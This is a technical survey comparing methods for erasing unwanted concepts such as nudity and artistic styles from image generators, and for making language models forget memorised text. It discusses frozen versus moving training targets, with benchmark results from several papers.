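For the main test, Kim and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries from the prompt "[country] body" and ran NudeNet, a nudity detector, on them. They also generated images from 30,000 everyday captions and evaluated them with three metrics. FID measures the distance between the set of generated images and a set of real photographs. LPIPS measures how different each image looks from the one the original model makes with the same caption and random seed. The CLIP score measures how well each image fits its caption, and is the only one of the three for which higher is better.

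| Model | Flagged for nudity | FID | LPIPS | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.18% | 21.35 | – | 0.277 |
| ESD-x-3, nudity erased | 14.32% | 13.81 | 0.159 | 0.269 |
| SDD, nudity erased | 1.68% | 15.42 | 0.180 | 0.267 |
| ESD-x-3, 20 concepts erased | 47.38% | 16.41 | 0.204 | 0.263 |
| SDD, 20 concepts erased | 12.62% | 15.14 | 0.244 | 0.256 |

The "3" in ESD-x-3 is the value of η. SDD left 84 of 5,000 images flagged, compared with 716 for ESD-x-3, but SDD altered everyday pictures slightly more. The unedited model has the worst score in the FID column, so a lower FID after an edit does not show that the edit was harmless. FID values from different papers are also not comparable, since Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.50 for the unedited model and Hong and colleagues measured 13.59.

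The lower rows of the table show the results of erasing 20 harmful concepts at once, including violence, self-harm and drug use. Kim and colleagues argue that ESD does worse here because the directions it subtracts for different concepts can cancel each other out. SDD avoids this by generating each training image from a single concept and then giving the student a prompt that lists all 20. But SDD also did worse, with a nudity rate more than seven times as high as when it erased nudity alone.

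It is also doubtful that a frozen target generally fails with a long list of concepts. Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u with η = 1 on the same 20 terms, and the share of inappropriate images for prompts in the "shocking" category fell from 52% to 16%. Erasing nudity alone lowered it only to 41%.

The choice of ESD-x is the weakest part of the 2023 comparison, since ESD's developers recommend ESD-u for nudity. Kim and colleagues did test ESD-u-3, measured a nudity rate of 43.30%, and chose ESD-x-3 as the stronger opponent. Their 2024 paper repeated the test with 10,000 captions and a slightly revised SDD that concentrates training on the middle denoising steps. This time ESD-u-3 did far better:

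| Model | Flagged as unsafe | Exposed body parts | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.18% | 32.14% | 16.64 | – |
| ESD-x-3 | 14.32% | 2.98% | 18.52 | 0.151 |
| ESD-u-3 | 4.44% | 0.48% | 18.50 | 0.225 |
| SDD | 2.78% | 0.60% | 17.36 | 0.167 |

The first column corresponds to the nudity rate of 2023, since the figures for the original model and ESD-x-3 are identical in both. SDD has almost no advantage over ESD-u-3 in removing nudity. It produces fewer unsafe images, but 30 with exposed body parts compared with ESD-u-3's 24. Its remaining advantage is in quality, since it changes everyday pictures less.

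Describing the concept better made more difference than the choice between these two methods. In the same paper, Kim and colleagues replaced the word "nudity" with an artificial word fitted to images that people had judged to show nudity. The unsafe rate fell to 0.80% for ESD-u-3, lower than SDD's rate with the original word, and to 0.28% for SDD.

### When training goes on too long

If training continues after the concept is gone, SDD's student starts to produce geometric patterns or plain backgrounds unrelated to the prompt, and the loss would not reveal the change. Kim and colleagues saw this mainly in the student and much less in the averaged model. They chose a learning rate that declines over the run partly to avoid it. They also recommend generating pictures from intermediate checkpoints, because the right stopping point depends on how many concepts the developer is erasing and how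 difficult they are.

Hong and colleagues found a worse outcome. With short sexual prompts, SDD's pictures turned into images of an army from about step 1,000, and the model "completely breaks" at step 2,000. Kim and colleagues also trained to 2,000 steps, but still saw recognisable Japanese settings in pictures for "Japan body". The results would be consistent if Hong and colleagues sampled from the student instead of the average. The difference in prompts may also have contributed.

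Kim and colleagues report that the share of images flagged by a nudity detector approached zero by step 2,000. Either a successful erasure or a ruined model would produce this result, because the detector passes a picture of soldiers or a plain grey square as safe.

Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used a vision-language model to sort each picture as safe, partial nudity, full nudity, or not relevant, meaning it contained no person. The methods they tested included RECE, which edits the weights directly. On one set of 79 prompts, NudeNet flagged 9% of RECE's pictures and 25% of SDD's. But 46% of RECE's pictures contained no person, compared with 4% for both SDD and the original model.

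They tested ESD and SDD on four sets of prompts. The table gives the share of pictures that contained a person and no full nudity:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Original | ESD | SDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiff | 142 | 64.1% | 85.9% | 90.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 79 | 45.6% | 78.5% | 88.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1,000 | 35.9% | 71.1% | 81.3% |
| P4DN | 151 | 25.2% | 64.9% | 72.2% |

SDD leads on every set, by 5 to 10 percentage points. The lead is at most about a dozen pictures on the smaller sets, but 102 on the largest. SDD also leads on every set when NudeNet is run on the same pictures. Quality on everyday captions was almost equal, with an FID of 4.73 for SDD and 4.91 for ESD, measured here against the original model's pictures instead of photographs. Two of the researchers also worked on SDD, though in this paper they promote a different method, which steers generation without changing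 any weights and scored between 84% and 97%.

These scores are lenient because they count partial nudity as a success. On P4DN, the judge rated only 27% of SDD's pictures and 15% of ESD's as fully safe. The "not relevant" category also misses some failures, since a picture of clothed soldiers would count as safe even if the user had asked for something else. But the retest makes it unlikely that SDD scored better because of blank or abstract pictures, as it produced no more pictures without people than ESD did on any of the four sets.

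### Why the teacher may not explain the difference

In the 2023 comparison, ESD and SDD differed in more than the source of the target. ESD took its target from a frozen copy of the model and added a push away from nudity, while SDD took its target from the current model without that push. ESD generated its training images with the student and kept the student's last weights as the finished model. SDD used an average of the student's weights for both. ESD trained for 1,000 steps and SDD for 1,500, with different learning-rate schedules.

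Some of these differences are unlikely to explain why SDD removed more nudity. Kim and colleagues trained ESD for 2,000 steps, but its pictures hardly changed after step 1,000 and still showed explicit body parts, so a longer run alone would not have made ESD match SDD. Releasing the averaged model improves quality but probably works against removal, since the average loses the concept later than the student does.

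The remaining differences are the source of the training pictures and the target, which is fixed and includes a push in ESD but moves and has no push in SDD. To isolate the effect of the moving target, a developer could run SDD as published but take the empty-prompt prediction from the frozen original. In the one-number example, this version disturbs the empty-prompt prediction less than SDD does whenever ρ is above zero, but it also erases less. The "nudity" prediction stops at 0 while the student's empty-prompt prediction ends at −ρ, so the word keeps a share ρ of its original effect, which guidance then amplifies. SDD's moving target removes this difference completely. If the frozen version also left more nudity in real pictures, the moving target would explain part of SDD's lead. Otherwise, the lead would come from dropping the push or from the slowly changing source of training pictures.

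## Erasing concepts from newer image generators

Neither ESD nor SDD lets the developer choose what the model draws instead of the unwanted concept. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) have the developer name an anchor concept to replace it. They remove Grumpy Cat, an internet-famous cat, by training the model to respond to "a cute little Grumpy Cat" as it does to "a cute little cat". Their anchor for Van Gogh's style is painting in general. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) uses "dressed person" as the anchor for nudity.

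### What an anchor fixes

The training target is the model's own noise prediction for the anchor prompt, given the same noisy picture z:

‖ε_θ(z, "Grumpy Cat") − sg(ε_θ(z, "cat"))‖

Kumari and colleagues derived this loss with a frozen copy of the original model supplying the "cat" prediction. But keeping two large networks loaded takes a lot of memory, so they instead took the prediction from the current weights and assumed that it would barely change. This assumption is risky because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so training on one prompt can easily affect the other. They therefore also trained the model on 1,000 cat pictures that the original model had generated beforehand. These pictures never change, so they keep the target from drifting, much as human labels do in Mean Teacher.

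They also tried a fixed target, the actual noise added to one of the saved pictures. Training then converged more slowly, with equal or worse results. The moving target did no visible harm in runs of about 100 steps, compared with SDD's 1,500. *SELECT* (2025) defines anchor-based erasure more strictly. Its target is the original model's behaviour on the anchor, which rules out this kind of drift.

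The developer chooses the anchor's name, but the model's training determines what the model associates with that name. Hong and colleagues note that replacing "bubble guns" with "guns" could also introduce war and violence. They try to avoid this by keeping only the strongest parts of the anchor's signal. The replacement also applies only to the prompts used in training. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting until they erased that phrase too.

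*SuMa* (2025) argues that an anchor gives training a clearer direction than ESD's push and so preserves image quality better. How much it preserves depends on the anchor. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested seven anchors for each object they erased. Synonyms disturbed other concepts least but removed the unwanted one least effectively. The best anchor was a closely related concept, such as one breed of spaniel in place of another. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as an empty prompt, so the empty prompt in SDD is probably not the least damaging anchor. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) has a language model propose anchors and prefers the parent category, such as "dog" for a spaniel, although a sibling concept preserved more in Bui and colleagues' tests.

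Some methods use anchors without treating them as replacements. *TEA* (2026) uses anchor prompts to mark the safe side of a boundary. Erasure still worked when the anchors were the original prompts with the unwanted word deleted.

### FlowErase-OPD: thirteen frozen teachers

Newer generators such as FLUX use flow matching. Their training connects a picture x₀ to random noise x₁ by a straight line, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, called the velocity:

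z = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with target x₁ − x₀

To generate a picture, the program starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity back towards t = 0 in steps. The velocity replaces Stable Diffusion's noise prediction, so developers can apply ESD's formula to it directly.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FlowErase-OPD*, remove twelve concepts at once from FLUX.1 Schnell: nudity, Van Gogh's style and ten kinds of object. They first use reinforcement learning to train twelve teachers, each a version of the model with one concept removed. They take the rewards from a nudity detector or from CLIP scores, so the information about what to remove comes partly from outside the model. They then freeze the teachers and train one student to imitate all of them.

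Training is on-policy. The student generates a picture from noise in 12 steps. At each step, the teacher for the concept in the prompt computes its own next position from the student's half-finished picture. The loss is half the squared distance between the student's next position and the teacher's, summed over the steps.

The frozen original model serves as a thirteenth teacher. It supplies targets for everyday captions from which the researchers have deleted words related to the twelve concepts. They call it the anchor teacher, although "anchor" here means a whole model, not a substitute concept. It takes up no extra memory because the student is the original model plus a small set of added weights, and the program can switch those weights off to run the original.

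Their ablation shows what each part contributes. The nudity column gives the detected nudity that remains as a share of the original model's, and the object column does the same for recognisable objects:

| Version | Nudity remaining | Objects remaining | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve erasure teachers | 11.29% | 4.60% | 45.33 |
| With the original model as an extra teacher | 32.56% | 5.27% | 41.36 |
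| With adaptive weighting as well | 10.96% | 0.62% | 42.05 |

Adding the original model improved the pictures but nearly tripled the remaining nudity. Many everyday captions describe people, and how the original model draws people overlaps with what the nudity teacher is meant to remove. A fixed preservation target can therefore preserve part of the unwanted concept.

Adaptive weighting addresses this by measuring how far the student still is from each erasure teacher after every round of training. Concepts with larger gaps get more training and a larger weight in the loss. The original model's share of the training stays between 15% and 30%, and falls if the hardest concept lags behind. The method smooths the measured gaps with an exponential moving average, which does not change the teachers' parameters.

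The last row of the table combines results from different training lengths. After 1,000 epochs (rounds of training), 10.96% of the nudity and 5.24% of the objects remained. After 4,000 epochs, the objects were down to 0.62%, but nudity had risen to 12.79%. Sun and colleagues explain that nudity received less weight as training went on, while the original model gained influence. So erasure can weaken even when every teacher is frozen, if the teachers' relative influence on the student changes.

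Using separate teachers helped. The detector found 602 exposed body parts for the original model. Applying the same reinforcement learning to all twelve concepts at once reduced that to 168, but raised FID from 21.98 to 64.74. The distilled student left 66 body parts, with an FID of 21.11, and the teacher specialised in nudity left 53. The student's result on nudity stayed between 11% and 12% whether three, five or twelve concepts were erased. None of these experiments used a moving teacher, so they cannot show whether freezing the teachers was necessary.

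The quality of the teachers mattered a great deal. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a teacher edited with ESD left 357 of 621 exposed body parts, and its student left 356. ESD did even worse on FLUX.1 Schnell, where it left 419 of 602.

### Few-step models and a distorted frozen target

FLUX.1 Schnell is a few-step model, trained to produce a picture in one to four steps. Full-step models use more steps, such as 50 by default for FLUX Dev and 28 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Ziv and Sharif (2026) found in *Haste Makes Waste?* that ESD works less well on few-step models, and they traced part of the problem to ESD's training target.

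That target depends on the difference between two of the frozen copy's predictions:

δ = v(z, "nudity") − v(z, ∅)

Developers often train a few-step model to reproduce a full-step model's guided output directly, so it no longer needs the guidance formula. If δ\* is the full-step model's difference and ω is its guidance scale, the few-step model's prediction for "nudity" is roughly v\*(z, ∅) + ωδ\*. If the empty-prompt prediction stayed the same, the few-step model's difference δ would equal ωδ\*, which has the right direction but is too long. However, the empty-prompt prediction also changes, as it can in SDD, and the speed-up training doesn't control how.

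Small changes matter because δ is a small difference between two large predictions. Each prediction has a length of about 700, while δ in FLUX Dev has a length of about 18 without guidance and 64 at the usual guidance setting. A shift of a few per cent in either prediction can alter δ completely.

Ziv and Sharif measured δ on 1,000 noisy versions of real photographs. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also ran NudeNet on pictures from 1,000 explicit prompts before and after erasure, using ESD and their own method, DICE:

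| Few-step model | Full-step model compared | Cosine similarity of δ | Length of δ, relative | Flagged before | After ESD | After DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX SCFM | FLUX Dev | 0.64 | about 1.4 times | 32.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| SD3.5 Turbo | SD3.5 Large | 0.30 | 1.2–3.9 times | 32.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| FLUX Schnell | FLUX Dev | 0.07 | 2–5 times | 23.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% |

On the full-step models, ESD lowered the rate from 25.6% to 5.7% for FLUX Dev and from 24.3% to 8.2% for SD3.5 Large. The comparison for FLUX Schnell is the least certain, because its developers have not disclosed which model they sped up. Some of the mismatch with FLUX Dev may arise because Schnell was made from a different model.

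Guidance explains the extra length well. FLUX Dev and FLUX SCFM take the guidance scale as an input, so the researchers could vary it. Raising it from 1 to 3.5 in FLUX Dev made δ 3.6 times as long, and raising it from 1 to 5 in FLUX SCFM made it 4.8 times as long, close to what the formula predicts. But guidance only multiplies δ by a number, which cannot explain its change in direction. Something else in the speed-up training must have caused that change, perhaps the uncontrolled changes to the empty-prompt prediction.

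These measurements suggest that a frozen target can be stable but wrong. ESD's frozen copy prevents drift during the edit, but the developer makes the copy after the speed-up, so it keeps any distortion already there. The erasure results fit this explanation, since ESD did worse where the direction was less accurate. It left 26% of the original nudity rate in FLUX SCFM, 47% in SD3.5 Turbo and 76% in FLUX Schnell.

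Differences in the models' fragility would produce the same ranking. Small random changes to the weights altered the predictions of FLUX Schnell about 4.4 times as much as those of FLUX Dev. The ratio was 2.3 for SD3.5 Turbo and 1.07 for FLUX SCFM. Three models are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

Two further experiments narrow down the cause a little. Both used EraseAnything, which combines ESD's loss with a penalty on the network's attention to the unwanted word. Training at a guidance scale of 1, which shortens δ, weakened erasure. The flagged share rose from 8.2% to 13.8% for FLUX Dev and from 16.3% to 26.3% for FLUX SCFM, so excess length alone does not explain the failures. In the second experiment, the researchers trained the edit on a full-step model and then transferred the added weights to its few-step version. This worked better than editing the few-step model directly,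 as one would expect if the few-step model's own target were faulty. But it also avoided training on a fragile model, which could also explain the improvement. Ziv and Sharif say they have not established a full causal explanation.

DICE, the proposed remedy, keeps ESD's frozen target but changes how training uses it. The distortion is largest when the picture is almost pure noise, and much of the on-policy training of a few-step model happens at those noise levels. DICE instead takes a finished picture from the frozen few-step model and adds a random amount of noise, with every level equally likely. It also uses EraseAnything's attention penalty and penalises departures from the frozen few-step model's predictions.

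When the researchers replaced the target in that last penalty with the ordinary flow-matching target, x₁ − x₀, the flagged share for SD3.5 Turbo rose from 3.2% to 12.5% and picture quality fell. The speed-up had already moved the model away from the ordinary target, so training towards that target partly undoes the speed-up. A frozen copy of the few-step model gives the same outputs as the student at the start, so using it as the target only discourages later changes. The copy can therefore be a good target for preserving what the model should keep, even when it is a poor target for what the model should forget.

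Returning to on-policy pictures lowered the nudity rate further in two of the three models, to 1.3% in FLUX SCFM, but visibly damaged their pictures. DICE's success with uniform noise levels suggests that ESD's target is usable over much of the noise range and does most harm near pure noise. The erasure is still incomplete. A second detector flagged 27% to 43% of DICE's pictures, and prompts optimised to defeat the edit succeeded up to half the time.

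### Choosing the target again during training

A developer can keep a frozen model as the teacher but change its prompt as the student changes. AGE, a method from Bui and colleagues, does this by searching at each step for a new anchor, the concept or mixture of concepts used to prompt the teacher, which here is the original model. The search maximises the sum of two distances. The first, which excludes synonyms of the unwanted concept, is between the student's prediction for that concept and the original model's prediction for the candidate anchor. The second, which finds neighbouring concepts that the edit is damaging, is between the two models' predictions for the candidate. Training then reduces both distances. When AGE was used to erase nudity, its search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

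In a test that removed five kinds of object and kept five others, a classifier's top five guesses included the right object for 95.6% of AGE's pictures of the kept objects, compared with 97.6% for the original model, 66.5% for Kumari and colleagues' method and 56.1% for ESD. AGE removed the unwanted objects about as well as Kumari and colleagues' method did.

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a changing prompt to make erasure harder to circumvent. A model that no longer draws nudity when asked for "nudity" may still do so for "erotic", or for a prompt that an attacker has optimised. AEGIS keeps ESD's push but replaces the word it pushes away from with an artificial one, which it adjusts in every epoch. The frozen original's prediction for this word should stay close to both its own and the student's current predictions for "nudity". This is meant to find the centre of a group of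 related words. A separate penalty keeps the student's weights near the original's, but applies only when it conflicts with erasure.

When erasing nudity, AEGIS resisted attacks better than the other methods Li and colleagues tested, and the quality of its everyday pictures stayed close to the original model's. AGE preserved picture quality slightly better, but most attacks on it succeeded. When Li and colleagues removed the changing target from AEGIS, attacks succeeded far more often and picture quality hardly changed. The changing target therefore seems to account for much of the resistance to attacks, while the control on the weights does more to preserve picture quality.

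The student affects only the artificial word, and the frozen original still computes the target. Errors in the student can lead to a badly chosen word, but they do not build up in the weights that compute the target, as they can with a current-model or EMA teacher. The ablation does not settle whether AEGIS needs to follow the student, since an artificial word fitted only to the frozen original might work as well.

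## Making language models forget by editing their own predictions

A language model can repeat private details, copyrighted articles or insecure code from its training data. One way to remove such a passage is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each update makes the passage's tokens less probable. This often ruins the model. *UNDIAL* and *Unilogit* instead take the model's own next-token probabilities, lower the probability of the unwanted token, and train the model to match the result. *UNDIAL* takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model, while *Unilogit* takes them from the model as it is being trained.

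### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Gradient ascent lowers the logit of each token in a memorised passage at a rate proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.2 when p is 0.8 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so the logit falls fastest after the model has already forgotten the token. Training minimises log p, which has no lower bound, so it never stops lowering the logit. Because every prediction depends on the same weights, these updates eventually damage the model's predictions on unrelated text too.

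Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a common alternative, multiplies the push by

2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

where p₀ is the original model's probability and β is a constant. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, but slowly. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.67 for a token whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value. NPO needs a frozen copy of the model to compute p₀, but the copy only slows the push and does not give training a place to stop.

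The tests in *UNDIAL* used GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, and passages it was known to have memorised. Extraction measures how much of a passage the model reproduces, counted in overlapping runs of three tokens. MAUVE measures how closely the model's writing resembles human text, and a higher score is better.

| Method | Setting | Extraction | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
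| Original model | – | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 epoch | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Gradient ascent | 3 epochs | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| Gradient ascent | 5 epochs | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| NPO | 1 epoch | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO | 2 epochs | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| *UNDIAL* | γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| *UNDIAL* | γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| *UNDIAL* | γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

After one epoch, NPO did as well as the edited target, but a second epoch of NPO destroyed the model's writing. The edited target's main advantage is therefore that the developer does not have to stop training at the right moment. At γ = 10, however, the edited target still raised the model's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, to almost four times the original's. Larger versions of GPT-Neo degraded less. With 1.3 billion parameters and γ = 3, extraction fell from 0.344 to 0.111, while MAUVE fell only from 0.781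 to 0.772.

### The two edits on five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and we want it to forget the first token.

*UNDIAL* subtracts γ from the first token's logit, which multiplies its odds by e^−γ. With γ = 3, the odds fall from 4 to about 0.2, and the probability falls to about 0.17. The other tokens share the remaining probability in their original proportions. If a developer applied the same rule to this output, the first token's probability would fall to about 0.01, and a third application would lower it to about 0.0005, but freezing the teacher prevents this repeated reduction.

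*Unilogit* sets the first token's target probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, which gives 0.20 here. It multiplies the other tokens' probabilities by four, so that they total 0.80 instead of 0.20. Applying the rule again changes nothing, because the first token is already at 0.20. If its probability fell lower, training toward the target would raise it again.

| | Unwanted | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
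|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| *UNDIAL* target, γ = 3 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| The same rule applied again | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| *Unilogit* target at the start | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| *Unilogit* after training in small steps | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

The last row differs from the one above it because training approaches the target in steps. Each update lowers the unwanted token's logit and raises the other logits by the same total amount, divided in proportion to their current probabilities. The second token gets half of the increase and the fifth gets a tenth, so the second token's probability rises relative to the others. A frozen target would correct this later, since the second token would overshoot 0.40 and training would bring it back down. *Unilogit* recomputes its target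 from the new output, so the new ratios carry over into the target and the old ones are lost.

Gradient ascent and NPO also raise the other tokens' logits in exactly these proportions, so on any one prediction *Unilogit*'s forgetting loss changes the logits in the same direction as theirs. It differs in the size of the change and in stopping when the probability of the token being forgotten reaches 1/|V|.

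The effect is larger with real vocabularies. Llama 2, which one of the tests below uses, has 32,000 tokens, so the target for the unwanted token is about 0.00003. If the same five tokens had nearly all the probability at the start, the second token would end with about 99% of the probability. This calculation assumes that the logits of one prediction can change independently. In a real network, training on other text also changes them, and a retain loss (a penalty for changing behaviour on the retain set) can restore some of the ratios.

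Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of this kind in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*. Their method, PROD, removes the unwanted token from the target completely, along with the least likely alternatives. They report, without giving measurements, that the model's output tended to collapse to the most frequent token when the target kept changing with the model, so they compute the target once from the initial model. The five-token example would lead us to expect this collapse, even more than with *Unilogit*, because the unwanted token's probability never quite reaches its target of zero and training keeps pushing it down.

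In PROD's tests, the model also collapsed with the fixed target when an optional setting gave the unwanted token a negative target probability, which adds gradient ascent to the loss. It collapsed sooner when the target probability was more negative. Training on a fixed target settles only if the model can reach the target or get arbitrarily close to it, which is impossible here because no model can output a negative probability.

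### Forgetting news articles

MUSE-News is an unlearning test built from BBC articles published after August 2023. Its developers trained one copy of Llama 2 7B on all of the articles and another only on the retain set, the articles a model should still remember after unlearning. Successful unlearning should make the first copy behave like the second.

*Unilogit* uses a moving target only for the articles to be forgotten. On the retain set, its loss penalises the KL divergence from the frozen original model's predictions. The table gives scores for completing the forgotten articles word for word, answering questions about them, and answering questions about the retained articles. Every edited model except the first NPO model was trained with the same kind of retain loss.

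| Model | Learning rate | Forgotten text | Forgotten facts | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 |
| Retrained without the articles | – | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 0.00001 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| NPO | 0.00001 | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00001 | 41.2 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| *UNDIAL*, γ = 2 | 0.00001 | 42.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 |
| *UNDIAL*, γ = 2 | 0.0001 | 22.6 | 25.9 | 30.8 |
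| *Unilogit* | 0.0000085 | 41.4 | 57.1 | 52.9 |
| *Unilogit* | 0.00000875 | 39.5 | 54.3 | 52.0 |

*Unilogit* balances forgetting and retention best here, but its lead is small. At nearly equal scores on retained facts, it scores about one point lower on forgotten facts than *UNDIAL* and a little over two points lower than gradient ascent. Raising *Unilogit*'s learning rate by 3% changed its score on forgotten facts by almost three points, and two runs listed with identical settings differ by 2.7 points on retained facts. All the models that kept the knowledge they were meant to retain still answered far more questions about the forgotten articles than the retrained model did.

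The comparison also tested the two edits at different strengths. For a token with a probability of 0.80, setting the probability to 1/32,000 means subtracting about 11.8 from its logit, whereas the tests of *UNDIAL* used γ = 2, 4 and 8. The difference in strength does not fully explain the difference in results, because *UNDIAL* at γ = 8 damaged retained facts more than *Unilogit* did and still removed less.

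The *UNDIAL* rows only partly support its claim to be robust. In its original tests on MUSE-News, UNDIAL's distance from reference models levelled off at several learning rates and values of γ, while the distance for gradient ascent and NPO kept growing. Those curves cover fewer than 200 steps, but longer runs on the memorised passages, up to 100 epochs with γ = 30, also stayed stable. In *Unilogit*'s tests, however, a tenfold increase in the learning rate cut UNDIAL's score on retained facts from 52.6 to 30.8. A run can do a great deal of damage before it stabilises, so a curve that levels off doesn't rule out such damage.

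### How close the models came to a retrained one

To check whether a partly trained student is a better guide to the retrained model than the original model is, *Unilogit* measures the KL divergence between each method's targets and the retrained model's predictions on 100 passages from the forget set. *UNDIAL*'s targets were no closer to the retrained model than the original model's unedited predictions, and increasing γ moved them further away. *Unilogit*'s targets were closer, and got closer still as training went on. Its finished model was also closer to the retrained model than the models trained with *UNDIAL* and NPO.

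*Unilogit* reports these results only as plots and does not specify which distribution comes first in the divergence. The order could matter a great deal. Suppose the retrained model gives an ordinary word a probability of 0.9, and *Unilogit*'s target for it is 1/32,000. If the other tokens keep their proportions, the divergence is about 9.0 with the retrained model first and 2.3 with the target first.

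The results are much less favourable on a membership test, which estimates whether an article was in a model's training data. MUSE-News scales the result so that the retrained model scores 0. The original model scores −99.8 and the *Unilogit* models score between −99.7 and −99.8, so an attacker could recognise the supposedly forgotten articles about as easily as before.

The best evidence for computing targets from the current weights is an ablation, again shown only as a plot. One version of *Unilogit* computed its targets from the frozen original model, using the same rule for the unwanted token. When both versions were tuned to preserve retained facts equally well, the one with current-model targets forgot more. The frozen version still did better than *UNDIAL*, so *Unilogit*'s way of editing predictions also helped.

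Both versions kept the retain loss, which pulls the student back towards the original model on similar news articles, so this result does not contradict the five-token example. It shows that a moving target can work well over ten epochs when combined with the retain loss. The experiment did not test a moving target alone or much longer training.

### Forgetting famous people without a retain set

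RWKU tests whether a model can forget what it knows about famous people. *Unilogit* used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for its tests, without a retain set, so nothing in the loss referred to the original model. "Related facts" in the table are facts closely related to those people that the model should keep. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences in the model's writing.

| Model | Learning rate | Forgotten facts | Related facts | Reasoning | Fluency |
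|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 68.4 | 77.5 | 43.2 | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000002 | 39.3 | 74.0 | 43.0 | 6.9 |
| NPO | 0.000002 | 19.3 | 60.0 | 43.2 | 6.7 |
| *UNDIAL* | 0.0000002 | 60.6 | 76.3 | 43.4 | 7.0 |
| *UNDIAL* | 0.00001 | 57.2 | 65.5 | 41.0 | 6.6 |
| *Unilogit* | 0.0000002 | 20.4 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 6.7 |
| *Unilogit* | 0.0000005 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 28.1 | 5.8 |

*Unilogit* forgot roughly as much as NPO at the lower learning rate and scored 5.7 points higher on related facts. The claim that it is robust to its settings is harder to accept, because multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 lowered the score on related facts by more than 22 points and reasoning by a third. *UNDIAL*, by contrast, hardly forgot more at a learning rate 50 times higher, but its score on related facts fell by almost 11 points.

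The loss of variety at *Unilogit*'s higher learning rate is consistent with a few tokens taking over the predictions. It could equally be a side effect of forgetting so much, and no version with a frozen target was tested at the same level of forgetting. *Unilogit* also reports that gradient ascent stayed close to *Unilogit*'s curve on RWKU until it went too far. That fits the calculation above, in which both methods push each prediction in the same direction and differ mainly in when they stop.

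### SHRED: leaving half the tokens alone

Both edits make every token of a forgotten passage less likely, including words that a model retrained without the passage would still predict, such as "of" after "because". A variant in *UNDIAL* that edits only nouns or named entities kept more of the model's writing quality at the same level of forgetting.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) chooses the tokens automatically. It runs the original model over a passage and ranks the tokens by the probability the model gives them. Names, dates and other specific details tend to have the lowest probabilities, even in a memorised text. By default, SHRED edits the targets for the lower half, removing the actual token and dividing its probability among the other possible tokens. For the remaining positions, it uses the original model's predictions unchanged. The teacher is frozen, and the unchanged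 half of the passage serves as a retain set.

A second version of SHRED is meant to remove paraphrases too. It also deletes the most likely alternatives, enough to cover 90% of the probability. With a frozen teacher, this deletion happens once. If the teacher changed along with the student, each update would produce new top alternatives to delete, so freezing the teacher matters much more for this version than for the simpler one.

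On MUSE-News, SHRED lowered the score for reproducing forgotten text from 0.584 to 0.202, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.208. Its membership score was −12.2, much closer to the retrained model's 0 than *Unilogit*'s. But its score on retained facts fell from 0.552 to 0.389, compared with 0.550 after retraining. *Unilogit* kept far more of this knowledge but forgot far less of the target text. On RWKU, with a slightly different Llama model, SHRED reduced the score on knowledge to be forgotten from 80.1 to 27.7 and general ability from 63.5 to 56.5.

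Hu and colleagues also tested the effect of training for too long, which few developers of these methods do. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. General ability stayed within 0.02 of its level for tens of thousands of steps after training had converged. It changed more when they edited every token, which makes the method nearly the same as *UNDIAL*. This is good evidence that training stays stable when the target is frozen and some positions are left unedited, though it comes from only one small benchmark.

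The measure of ability is a combined score, so it can stay flat or rise even when the model loses some of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. In one comparison, it rose from 0.63 to 0.66 after unlearning, although the model's average probability for correct answers about the authors it was supposed to remember fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Answers about real authors and world facts had improved enough to make up for the loss.

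Requests to forget rarely arrive all at once, and repeated requests are harder for methods that use a frozen teacher. Hu and colleagues gave the model three successive requests on TOFU, each including the authors from the previous one. General ability fell by 0.08 with SHRED, compared with about 0.15 with NPO. *UNDIAL* kept retained knowledge above 0.4 over four requests on MUSE-News, while gradient ascent and NPO ended near zero.

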